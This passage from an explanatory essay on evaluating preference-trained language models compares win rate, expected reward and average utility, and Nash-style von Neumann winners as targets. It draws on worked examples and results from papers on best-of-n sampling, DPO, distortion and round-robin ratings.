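The best setting is about 30 draws by win rate but only two by average reward, and at 30 draws the system's average reward is far below that of the policy it started from. A disastrous response loses 100 points of reward but at most one comparison. Missing a rare response with a very large reward also has little effect on the win rate, as Sriraman and Block observe. Huang and colleagues' proof that best-of-n falls short depends on such responses.

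The optimality result is a worst-case guarantee. Sriraman and Block show that best-of-n's win rate falls short of any target policy's by at most roughly $n\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})$, plus a term that shrinks as n grows, because more draws are more likely to include a response as good as the target's. A matching lower bound shows that no other method using the same draws and scores can guarantee much better. The guarantee requires a well-chosen n, since the first term grows with n. At 1,000 draws in the table, the system loses to the original policy even by win rate. To avoid this, Sriraman and Block propose a variant that returns a random response from a fixed top fraction of the draws, so more draws cannot lead to ever more extreme choices.

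The two papers do not contradict each other, because they measure success, error and distance from the original policy differently. When answers are simply right or wrong, the difference disappears, and a well-tuned best-of-n is already optimal under Huang and colleagues' own analysis. In one of their experiments, on school mathematics problems, accuracy rose with n at first and then fell. Their alternative method avoided the fall, although Sriraman and Block note that a well-tuned best-of-n did better or needed fewer draws in most of those experiments.

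Sriraman and Block suggest that the earlier verdict was an artifact of its assumptions, but that follows only for someone who already accepts win rate as the goal. They also prove that a small pairwise error places no limit on how much expected reward a method can lose, so a reward model that orders nearly all pairs correctly offers little assurance to anyone who cares about the −100. They respond that if comparisons are the only evidence, it is unclear whether a true numerical reward exists. Nobody could learn from the judge's choices whether the disasters deserved −100 or −1, but someone who has seen the harm they caused has other evidence.

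### When a lower loss means a lower win rate

Win rate can also be the target of training. Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, prefer it as an objective because it is closer to what common benchmarks report and needs no explicit reward model. Zhang and Ranganath add a theoretical reason based on a property they call win rate-correspondence. An objective has this property if improving it always improves the win rate, which is automatically true when the objective is the win rate itself.

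Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does not have it. DPO skips the reward model and trains the policy on recorded pairs. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the quantity that training reduces is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

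The loss falls when the policy raises the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one, regardless of how often the policy writes either.

A policy can minimize the loss and still have a low win rate, as in this example of the kind Zhang and Ranganath describe. Suppose the predecessor writes responses A and B equally often and almost never writes C, so the recorded pairs contain only A and B. The judge prefers A to B 80% of the time and prefers either of them to C 99% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the loss is lowest when the policy is four times as likely to write A as B. A policy that writes A 8% of the time, B 2% and C 90% therefore minimizes the loss, but its win rate over the predecessor is about 7%.

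Fresh pairs, with one response from the current policy and one from the predecessor, would expose the problem with C, but they do not restore the correspondence. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath, again with $\beta = 1$, the judge prefers A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and A to C 93% of the time.

| | Predecessor | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes A | 10% | 60% | 56% |
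| Writes B | 50% | 7% | 43% |
| Writes C | 40% | 33% | 1% |
| DPO loss on fresh pairs | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| KL divergence from predecessor | 0 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| **Win rate over predecessor** | 50% | 69.3% | 70.8% |

Training that moved the policy from Q to P would reduce the loss while lowering the win rate and moving the policy further from the predecessor. This is because DPO treats the policy's probabilities as a prediction of the judge's choices, and the loss measures how good that prediction is. Q has almost stopped writing C, so its probabilities imply that the judge prefers B to C 97% of the time. The true figure is 60%, and the loss penalises the overestimate even though replacing C with B makes the answers better. The difference in win rate is only 1.5 points here, but the earlier case shows that it can be very large.

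The lesson for developers is to choose between saved versions of a DPO-trained model by win rate instead of loss. Zhang and Ranganath think the mismatch between the two also helps explain why stopping DPO very early often works well.

Win rate-correspondence holds only for the particular $h$ in the objective, so training that raises the logit version of win rate can still lower the ordinary win rate. With a KL penalty, an improvement in the objective guarantees only that the win rate has risen or the policy has moved closer to the reference. In Zhang and Ranganath's experiments, how well the optimization succeeded mattered more than the choice of win-rate objective.

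### The judge, the opponent and the data

The uniqueness theorem shows how to summarise any judge's preferences, whether or not they are worth summarising. For example, if the judge always picks the longer answer, a policy that pads its answers can win nearly every comparison, and its win rate still meets both of Zhang and Ranganath's conditions.

The argument applies equally to any opponent, so it gives no reason to choose the predecessor. In the squared-reward example, the even policy beat the predecessor 80% of the time and the uneven one 50%. Against an opponent whose responses always earn 7, the even policy would never win, while the uneven policy would still win half the time. The ranking reverses even though the judge is the same and the preferences are not circular. Sriraman and Block extend their best-of-n guarantee to other opponents, but it weakens in proportion to the largest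 ratio, across all responses, of the opponent's probability of giving a response to the original policy's. For a much stronger outside model, that ratio could be very large.

Preference data can also leave out what matters. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that when the judge is a group of people, the same choices can come from populations that differ in how much they stand to gain or lose. Suppose the members of two populations all choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. In the first, everyone picks response A over response B 60% of the time, which implies that each person gains 0.41 points from A. In the second, two thirds of people pick A 90% of the time, and the remaining third pick it once in a thousand times. The overall share for A is again 60%, but the average person loses 0.84 points from A. A win rate cannot distinguish the two populations, although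 A is the better response for the first and B for the second.

Zhang and Ranganath limit their conclusion to evaluation "based on preference data alone". Within that limit their case is strong, because a developer who has only comparisons and accepts averaging has no grounds for reporting anything other than some form of win rate. Whitfill and Slocum object to relying on preference data alone. They prove that no training method restricted to better-or-worse judgments can always find the model its developer would most prefer, because correcting a dangerous medical error and slightly improving style each count as one win.

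## The view that expected reward or utility is the right measure

Some of a model's answers have much larger consequences for users than others. Expected reward reflects these differences, while win rate largely does not. When users want different things, the usual measure is average utility, where a response's utility is its value to a particular user.

### Winning more often while getting worse

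Suppose the predecessor always scores 0, and its successor scores −2 in 60% of cases and +10 in the other 40%. The successor's average reward is 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 10 = +2.8. If the judge always picks the higher-scoring response, the successor wins only 40% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it wins 0.6 × σ(−2) + 0.4 × σ(10), or about 47%. Reversing the signs of the successor's scores gives a model that wins most comparisons but has an average reward of −2.8.

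| Successor's scores | Average reward | Win rate, higher score always wins | Win rate, Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (60%), +10 (40%) | +2.8 | 40% | 47% |
| +2 (60%), −10 (40%) | −2.8 | 60% | 53% |

With a Bradley-Terry judge, win rate reflects the size of a reward lead, but only weakly. A response that leads by 2 points already wins 88% of the time, so increasing the lead to 10 can add at most 12 percentage points. The gain in expected reward, which under this model is the average logit of the judge's preference probabilities, has no such upper limit.

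The difference between win rate and expected reward matters most for rare, severe failures. If a successor fails on 1% of prompts, those failures can lower its win rate by at most one percentage point, whether they annoy users or injure them. Suppose its reward is 1 point higher than its predecessor's in 99% of cases and 1,000 points lower in the rest. It wins 99% of comparisons with a consistent judge and 72% with a Bradley-Terry judge, but its average reward is about 9 points lower.

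Expected reward accounts for rare failures only if the test includes some of them. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 responses, about 37% of random samples of 1,000 responses will not contain it, and the average reward in those samples will look excellent. Developers therefore have to test with prompts chosen to provoke such failures, then weight the results by how common those prompts are in real use.

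Losses in professional work vary in severity too. Patwardhan and colleagues compare models with human professionals on a benchmark and report severity ratings for the tasks GPT-5 lost. Most of the losing work was acceptable but subpar, and about 29% was bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that was catastrophic. Each loss lowers the win rate by the same amount, whatever its severity.

### When users want different things

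Suppose each user's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1, and that users choose according to the Bradley-Terry model with sharpness $k$:

$$P(\text{user picks } y \text{ over } y') = \sigma\big(k\,[u(y) - u(y')]\big)$$

Users pick the response that is better for them more reliably when the sharpness is higher. Let $k = 5$, and suppose a new model raises utility by 0.4 for 60% of users and lowers it by 0.9 for the other 40%. The first group picks the new model 88% of the time and the second about 1% of the time. The new model's win rate is therefore 53%, but average utility falls by 0.12 (0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.9 = −0.12).

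At this sharpness, a win rate can be as high as about 63%, well above 53%, without any gain in average utility. It reaches 63% if utility falls from 1 to 0 for 26% of users and rises by 0.35 for the other 74%. Above 63%, average utility must have risen. At a sharpness of 10 the limit is about 74%, so the handbook's 65% threshold for a strong improvement would guarantee a gain at the lower sharpness but not at 10, and developers rarely know which sharpness applies.

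### How much utility comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility a training method can lose by learning from comparisons. Their measure, distortion, takes the worst case over all possible populations of users, given unlimited data:

$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\text{populations}} \; \frac{\text{highest achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility of the trained policy}}$$

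A distortion of 1 means the method always finds the best policy, and a distortion of 2 means it may achieve only half the possible average utility. In the basic setting, each user makes one comparison, so the method cannot identify which users have similar tastes.

The average of users' choices gives strong preferences too little weight, because the chance of picking a response follows a logistic curve, which flattens out as the response's lead in utility grows. If the chance rose linearly with that lead, the average choice would reveal the average difference in utility.

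Gölz and colleagues prove that some loss is unavoidable by constructing a population in which every comparison is a draw. For example, let $k = 5$ and suppose there are many possible responses, including A. About 2.5% of users have a utility of 1 for A and 0 for everything else. The remaining 97.5% have a utility of 0 for A and 0.01 for everything else. The minority almost always picks A, while the majority is nearly indifferent and picks A slightly less than half the time. These effects cancel out, so A and every other response win exactly half their comparisons. No method could identify A from this data, even though its average utility is 2.5 times that of any other response.

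For any sharpness, this construction gives a minimum distortion for methods that see one comparison per user:

$$D(k) = \frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

Nash learning from human feedback, which seeks a policy that no permitted rival beats more than half the time, achieves this minimum distortion. RLHF has higher distortion. With no limit on KL divergence, its distortion is at most $D(k)^2$, and when $k$ is large it is at least about $k$, which is about twice that of Nash learning.

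| Sharpness $k$ | How often a user picks a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF, no KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |

Limiting the KL divergence from a reference policy leaves the Nash learning bound unchanged, provided the comparison is with the best policy within the same limit. Under this limit, however, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $k$, and it can be unbounded if the two responses in each pair are not drawn independently.

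For example, suppose there are three responses, X, Y and Z, and $k = 5$. For 3% of users, Y has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. For the remaining 97%, Z has a utility of 1, X has 0.2 and Y has 0. Nearly all the recorded comparisons involve Z. Y beats Z 3.6% of the time and X beats Z 3.2% of the time, so the reward model scores Y above X. The reference policy almost never produces Z, so the KL limit in effect leaves only X and Y as options. RLHF therefore favors Y, with an average utility of 0.03, over X, with an average of 0.19. Users prefer X to Y 71% of the time, but the data contain too few direct comparisons of the two to change the scores.

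These results support utility as the goal, but not maximising a reward fitted to comparisons. Nash learning, which uses win rates, has the better guarantee of average utility. The inequality behind that guarantee also applies to a single upgrade, so a successor that wins at least half the time keeps at least $1/D(k)$ of its predecessor's average utility, or 39% when $k = 5$.

The bounds assume every user follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same sharpness, and that utilities are comparable between people. They also describe the worst case, and distortion may be much lower in real populations. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) tested this with people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated comparison per person and measured utility from ratings not used in training. Nash learning's distortion averaged 1.28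 in the group it served worst. Their method, which can give different groups different answers, reduced this to 1.08. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among all the responses a language model could write.

### The same loss without disagreement

A win rate can also mislead when everyone agrees. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, treat prompts as the voters. In their account, training mostly teaches a model when to use strategies it already has, and the model cannot always tell which prompt needs which strategy. The following example is similar to one of theirs, with three equally common prompts:

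| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful strategy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.87 |
| Direct strategy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |

A model that switches from the careful strategy to the direct one beats its predecessor on two prompts out of three, a win rate of 67%, but its average utility falls by almost a quarter. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any model and any method trained only on comparisons, there is some utility function for which the result falls short of the best achievable by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons.

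They suspect that comparisons discourage careful reasoning for this reason. To test this, they took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and found two correct answers to each, one of which backtracked to check or revise earlier steps. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human annotator, chose the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. However, both answers were always correct, so the test left out questions where backtracking would have won the comparison by correcting a wrong answer.

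### A reward model that misorders 1% of pairs

Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error does not limit the loss of expected reward. Their proof relies on the reward model giving its top score to a few worthless responses as well as to valuable ones.

Suppose 90% of a policy's responses are ordinary and worth 0, and the reward model gives the other 10% the same top score. Nine in ten of these top-scoring responses are worth $V$, and the rest, 1% of all responses, are worth 0. The reward model's pairwise error is about 1%. A method that returns a random top-scoring response earns $0.9V$ on average, while the best policy earns $V$. The method's win rate over the original policy is about 5 percentage points below the best policy's, whatever the value of $V$, but its loss in expected reward is $0.1V$, which grows in proportion to $V$.

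The proof therefore depends on rewards having no upper limit. If no response can have a reward above 1, the loss of expected reward in this example is at most 0.1. A developer who can limit rewards therefore has some of the assurance that the pairwise error alone does not give.

### If there are only comparisons

Defenders of win rate reply that nobody can observe $V$, or any other reward, when comparisons are the only data. Even then, some improvements are worth more than others. Correcting a wrong dose of medicine, for example, does more good than correcting a spelling mistake.

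Developers also can't safely infer the size of a gain from how consistently judges choose. Whitfill and Slocum point out that judges would pick the corrected text nearly every time in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat the corrections as equally important. Zhao and colleagues add that developers would need to know in advance how consistency relates to strength of preference. They also show that even unlimited comparisons may not be enough if each response's chance of winning is proportional to its utility, which is another form of the Bradley-Terry model.

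More reliable judges do not solve the problem. Brodkey and colleagues explain that as judges become more reliable, their choices follow the order of utilities more closely but give less information about how strong the preferences are.

A win rate gives every comparison equal weight, so using one still involves a judgement about how much each gain matters. Comparisons alone cannot show that equal weights are right. The reply does succeed against developers who, without other evidence, present the average score of a reward model trained on comparisons as the size of an improvement.

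### Where magnitudes can be measured

Task success is the easiest magnitude to measure. *GDP.xlsx* (2026) tests models on professional workbooks, with five attempts per task. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 38.3% of attempts, the highest score of the 20 model configurations tested and 28 percentage points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. A judge who cared only about success would give it a 64% win rate over the older model. That figure would reflect the improvement but not that the new model still fails most attempts.

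Success rates can also hide the size of a failure. *GDP.pdf* (2026), a test on professional documents, counts an answer as a pass only if it meets every required criterion, so an answer that misses one criterion scores the same as one that misses them all. A graded rubric distinguishes between the two, but someone has to decide how many points each criterion is worth.

Money provides a common scale for some tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues value each task at the time it takes a professional multiplied by the median hourly wage for the occupation. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) credits an AI system with the task's full value if its work wins or ties against the expert's, and with nothing if it loses. This gives larger tasks more weight, but losing work scores zero whether it needs a small correction or would cost the client money. Including harm would require negative values, which severity ratings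 could help set.

Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected these amounts for more than 25,000 pairs. Labelers reported that giving an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than simply choosing a response. In one experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, so labelers could also say which model they preferred overall. A version of DPO trained on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO.

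They also trained full chat models with both methods and compared them on held-out pairs:

| | Ordinary DPO | DPO trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |

The amounts seem to have made almost no difference when judged by an unweighted count, but the weighted count suggests that they shifted the model's successes towards the prompts people cared about most and made its style somewhat worse.

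The amounts are a limited measure of utility because nobody actually paid, and the method assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person however much they have already spent. To put labelers on a common scale, Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation. This makes prompts comparable for one person but removes differences in how much people care, so it would not settle whether the 40% of users who lose 0.9 should outweigh the 60% who gain 0.4.

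Developers may not need many such measurements. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that a small number of numerical ratings can keep distortion below a fixed limit, and that this number grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. One way to collect these ratings is to flag especially poor responses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes signals that are easier to collect, such as two comparisons from each person, a choice of the best of three responses, or the time a person takes to choose. Each can provide more information about strength of preference than a single comparison, though the proofs for the first two require assumptions about how preferences vary. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that a model can learn faster from noise-free reward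 differences than from preferences.

For some responses, there is little to measure except preference. A letter of condolence, for example, has no pass mark or market price, so the expected reward for a warmer version would mostly reflect the scale that someone chose. A win rate is easier to defend in such cases.

Even if utility were measured perfectly, developers would still have to choose how to combine it across users. In an example from *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, one response is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. Both have an average utility of 2, but a developer who wants to protect the worst-off users would choose the first. Kim and colleagues also warn that maximising reward can hide a collapse in the variety of a model's answers. Gölz and colleagues themselves regard high average utility as necessary but not sufficient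 for serving a diverse population.

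## The view that a policy should be measured against many rivals

A win rate over the predecessor measures a policy against a single opponent. Training can raise it by exploiting that opponent's weaknesses, producing a policy that may do badly against all others. Supporters of a third view therefore still compare policies, but they look for one that no rival beats.

### Fourteen policies compared in pairs

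In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) trained 13 policies for summarising text from the same predecessor. A larger model, PaLM 2 Large, judged every pairing of the 13 policies and their predecessor. The table shows five of the 14, with averages calculated from the published results.

| Policy | Win rate over predecessor | Average over all 13 rivals | Worst result |
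|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | – | 2% | 1% |
| Trained to beat the predecessor | 94.3% | 28% | 15% |
| Trained to beat itself | 98.3% | 58% | 41% |
| Trained to beat a blend of itself and the predecessor | 98.2% | 66% | 53% |
| Trained on a reward model | 99.0% | 59% | 40% |

All 13 trained policies beat the predecessor 94% to 99% of the time, but their win rates against one another range from 15% to 85%. The reward-model policy has the highest win rate over the predecessor but loses to the blend-trained policy 60% of the time. The blend-trained policy beats all 13 of its rivals, although it ties for sixth in win rate over the predecessor.

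The policy trained only to beat the predecessor loses to the other 12 trained policies. It also has the lowest win rate of all 13 against the predecessor, so it probably learned too little from a weak opponent rather than overspecialising in beating it. Once a policy wins nearly every comparison, better answers barely raise its score, and the KL penalty discourages further change. Munos and colleagues did not tune each method and caution against using the results to rank them. The table is better evidence that win rate over a weak predecessor does little to distinguish strong policies.

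### The von Neumann winner

Every policy has some rival that does best against it. The von Neumann winner is the policy whose result against its most dangerous rival is as high as possible:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\, W(\pi, \pi')$$

Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues introduced the concept in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) and took its name from game theory. In the underlying game, one player picks $\pi$ and scores $W(\pi,\pi')$, while the other picks $\pi'$ and scores $1 - W(\pi,\pi')$.

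Let $v$ be the highest score the first player can guarantee. Both players choose from the same policies under the same rules, so the second player can also guarantee at most $v$, and the lowest score to which the second can hold the first is $1-v$. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, these two scores are equal when players may randomise, so $v = 1-v = ½$. A von Neumann winner therefore wins at least half the time against every rival in the game.

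Randomising is essential because there may be no single policy that beats all the others. If one policy does, it is the only von Neumann winner. The blend-trained policy is an example among the 14 above.

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest game without such a policy. The same pattern can arise when a judge prefers whichever answer is better on two features out of three. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) gives this rule as a source of circular preferences. Suppose the features are accuracy, brevity and tone, and a model can write three kinds of answer. If each kind is best on one feature, second on another and worst on the third, and no two kinds share a rank on any feature, the judge's preferences form a circle.

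Let a policy play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$. Against a rival that always plays rock, rock ties and paper wins, so the policy's win rate is $r/2 + p$. A von Neumann winner needs at least one half against each fixed choice:

$$\tfrac{r}{2} + p \ge \tfrac12, \qquad \tfrac{p}{2} + s \ge \tfrac12, \qquad \tfrac{s}{2} + r \ge \tfrac12$$

The left-hand sides add up to $\tfrac32(r+p+s) = \tfrac32$, and so do the right-hand sides, so all three must be equalities. Since $\tfrac12 = \tfrac12(r+p+s)$, the first equality gives $p = s$ and the second gives $s = r$, so the policy plays each option a third of the time. No other rival can do better against this policy, because every rival is a mixture of the three fixed choices.

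Now suppose the predecessor plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper gives the highest win rate over it, 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 62.5%, but loses every game to a rival that always plays scissors. The even mixture never falls below a 50% win rate against any rival, but it also gets only 50% against the predecessor, so on that measure it would count as no improvement.

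### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues turn the max-min game into a training method. They train a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates how likely people are to prefer the first. They then look for the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can gain by switching policies. Because the game is symmetric, a von Neumann winner playing against itself is an equilibrium.

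Maximising the win rate over a fixed reference is a simpler problem. Each response has a fixed chance of beating the reference, so without a KL penalty the best policy always gives the response with the highest chance. In Nash learning the opponent changes as the policy does, so a response that becomes too common also becomes a target. The version that did best in the table draws the opponent's responses from a blend of the current policy $\pi$ and the reference:

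$$\pi'(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)^{1-\lambda}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the opponent is the fixed reference, and with $\lambda = 0$ the policy plays against itself. The best policy used $\lambda = 0.125$. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) say the method is motivated by the hope that an equilibrium policy will be more robust because it is less specific to the policy that generated the training data. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, seek an equilibrium policy through self-play alone.

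Munos and colleagues also argue that the equilibrium can represent a divided public better than a reward model does. Their example has three responses and three types of people, each with a preference about only one pair. Type 1 prefers B to A, type 2 prefers A to C, and type 3 prefers C to B. If type 1 makes up 31.3% of the population and the others 34.3% each, a fitted reward model scores A slightly highest, and a policy that maximises reward always answers A. If type 1 grows to 35.3% and the other types shrink, the policy switches to always answering B. The equilibrium policy changes only slightly, from answering A 34% of the time, B 34% and C 31% to 32%, 32% and 35%. The example doesn't show whether people would like a model that varies its answers in this way.

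In practice, Nash learning includes a KL penalty for both players. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the solution a β-regularized von Neumann winner. The penalised game is still symmetric, so its value is still one half, but that half now includes the penalties. Moving them to the other side gives a guarantee for the ordinary win rate:

$$W(\pi^*, \pi') \;\ge\; \tfrac12 + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

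Suppose $\beta = 0.01$ and the solution's KL divergence from the reference is 5. The solution then wins at least 55% of the time against the reference and at least 50% against any rival with a divergence of 5 or less. Against a rival with a divergence of 15, the guarantee drops to 40%. The penalty therefore strengthens the guarantee against the predecessor but weakens it against distant rivals, such as a much stronger outside model.

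### Why a shared reference cannot rank two policies

Developers often avoid comparing every pair by testing each policy against the same reference. The caution in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* against ranking policies by such scores applies even with a perfectly consistent judge. Suppose the judge always picks the higher-scoring response and the reference always scores 5:

| | Scores | Win rate over reference |
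|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 6 (70%), 1 (30%) | 70% |
| Policy B | 10 (60%), 4 (40%) | 60% |

A looks better, but it beats B only when A scores 6 and B scores 4, which happens in 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of comparisons, so B wins the other 72%. The comparison with the reference records whether a response scored above 5, but not by how much. With different scores but the same two win rates over this reference, A's win rate against B could be anywhere from 28% to 82%.

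The paper's data contain a milder case. One version of the Gemma 3 4B model, fine-tuned on example answers, had a win rate of 50.1% over the original, counting ties as half a win. After further reinforcement learning, the win rate over the original rose to 58.4%. If the fine-tuned version and the original were interchangeable as opponents, the final model should also have scored 58.4% against the fine-tuned version. It scored 60.8%, but the difference is small enough to be chance. The reward-model and blend-trained policies in the summarisation experiment are a clearer example, because their head-to-head result reverses their ranking by win rate against the predecessor.

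The choice of reference affects whole rankings too. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) ranked 22 models on 750 prompts, using each model in turn as the shared reference, and compared the results with a ranking based on every pairing. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the ranking from the best reference had 5 of the 231 pairs of models in the wrong order, and the ranking from the worst had 21. The worst reference was o3, the strongest model in the set. It beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts gave no information about how the others ranked. Models of middling strength made better references. A predecessor that loses 98% of comparisons has a similar defect to o3, because it loses too often to show which of the stronger models is better.

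### Round-robin ratings

No evaluator can test a policy against every possible rival. The practical substitute is a round robin, in which each model meets every other model in a pool. For a developer, the pool might contain past checkpoints, meaning versions saved during earlier training, and competitors' models. The evaluator then fits a Bradley-Terry model to the results, with one rating per model in place of one reward per response. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, combines people's votes in this way. Ratings often appear on the Elo scale, familiar from chess, where the expected win rate is

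$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points corresponds to a 64% win rate, and a lead of 400 points to 91%.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this approach on 20 models, using AlpacaEval's prompts and a GPT-4 Turbo judge. Replacing the fixed opponent with a round robin raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 82.1% to 86.3% on Kendall's measure, which is based on how many pairs of models appear in the same order in both rankings. This modest gain suggests that the extra opponents brought the ranking closer to people's votes.

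The number of pairings grows roughly with the square of the number of models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues needed 173,250 comparisons per judge to compare all pairs of 22 models, but only 16,500 to compare each with a single reference. A developer who adds one model to an existing pool can reuse the old results and run only the new pairings. Xu and colleagues cut the new model's opponents from 19 to 5 in a pool of 20 by matching it with models near its current rating, much as Swiss-system chess tournaments do.

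Comparing a model with many rivals is unnecessary if the only question is whether it should replace another model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues themselves recommend direct comparison when there is a natural baseline, and the predecessor is a natural baseline when a developer is deciding whether to upgrade.

### Cycles, copies and weak pools

A single rating cannot represent circular preferences. Rock, paper and scissors receive equal ratings after a round robin, which predicts a 50% win rate in every pairing, although the same move always wins each pairing. Munos and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to preferences between responses matches each response's average win rate over the mix of responses in the data, but can be wrong about individual pairings.

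The ratings therefore depend on which models are in the pool. Suppose an evaluator adds a second copy of rock. Paper now beats two of its three opponents, rock averages 50%, and scissors beats only one of three. Paper moves to the top and scissors to the bottom, even though no model has changed. A pool with a dozen checkpoints from one training run could have this problem, because any model that beats those checkpoints would gain a dozen wins. Dudík and colleagues point out that copies do not affect the von Neumann winner. In this example, the two rocks would share rock's third of the probability.

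The von Neumann winner also depends on which rivals are in the pool. If only rock and paper are available, the winner always plays paper, which loses every game against scissors if scissors is added. The guarantee is also an average over a chosen set of prompts, so when the rivals are a fixed list of models, the winner could lose most comparisons on letters of condolence and make up for them with wins on explanations. Nash learning uses wins predicted by the preference model, so errors in that model weaken the guarantee for real judges.

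A policy that no rival beats can still be bad. Every pool of models has a von Neumann winner, even if all the models are bad. The winner's guaranteed win rate is always one half, so it does not measure progress from one year's pool to the next. The distortion bounds of Gölz and colleagues do limit how much average utility a Nash policy can lose, but only if users choose according to the Bradley-Terry model.

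Zhang and Ranganath see no clear reason why one policy's gain in the game should always be the other's loss, or why the score should be the plain win rate. If the players instead maximise the average logarithm of the preference probability, their scores no longer add up to a constant, and the symmetry argument for one half no longer applies.

### When one opponent is enough

If the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, one opponent is enough when searching for the best possible policy, because the policy that Zhang and Ranganath identify as optimal is the same for every opponent.

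The ranking of imperfect policies can depend on the opponent even when Bradley-Terry holds exactly. Munos and colleagues give an example with a weak response (reward 0), a middling one (ln 2 ≈ 0.69) and a strong one (ln 9 ≈ 2.20). Suppose one policy always gives the middling response, while another gives the weak one two thirds of the time and the strong one otherwise.

| | Always middling | Weak or strong |
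|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Win rate over an opponent that is always weak | 66.7% | 63.3% |
| Win rate over an opponent that is always strong | 18.2% | 23.3% |
| Head to head | 50.5% | 49.5% |

If the predecessor always gave the weak response, a developer would choose the middling policy. Against a strong competitor, the erratic policy does better, because its occasional strong answers win half the time, while middling answers rarely win.

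## When a gain in reward guarantees a win rate above one half

Reinforcement learning can raise a policy's average reward without making a judge prefer it to its predecessor more than half the time, because a few large gains can outweigh many small losses. A win rate above one half is guaranteed if training multiplies the probability of each of the predecessor's responses by a factor that increases with the response's reward. Training with a KL penalty aims at such a policy, but a real network can differ from it enough that its win rate falls below one half.

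### Guarantees on expected reward

The classic policy-improvement bounds concern a policy that takes a sequence of actions, such as a language model writing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The advantage of an action is the extra reward the old policy can expect from taking that action and then continuing as usual. A new policy that favours high-advantage actions should earn more, but it will also reach situations that the old policy rarely reached, where the old advantages are a poor guide.

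Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, limited this risk for updates that mix a small share of a new policy into the old one. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the bound to any update:

$$R(\pi) \;\ge\; R(\pi_0) + A - \frac{4\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathrm{KL}_{\max}$$

Here $R$ is expected reward, and $A$ is the total advantage of the new policy's actions in the situations the old policy reaches. $\varepsilon$ is the largest possible advantage, and $\mathrm{KL}_{\max}$ is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any situation. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If $A$ exceeds the last term, expected reward must have risen.

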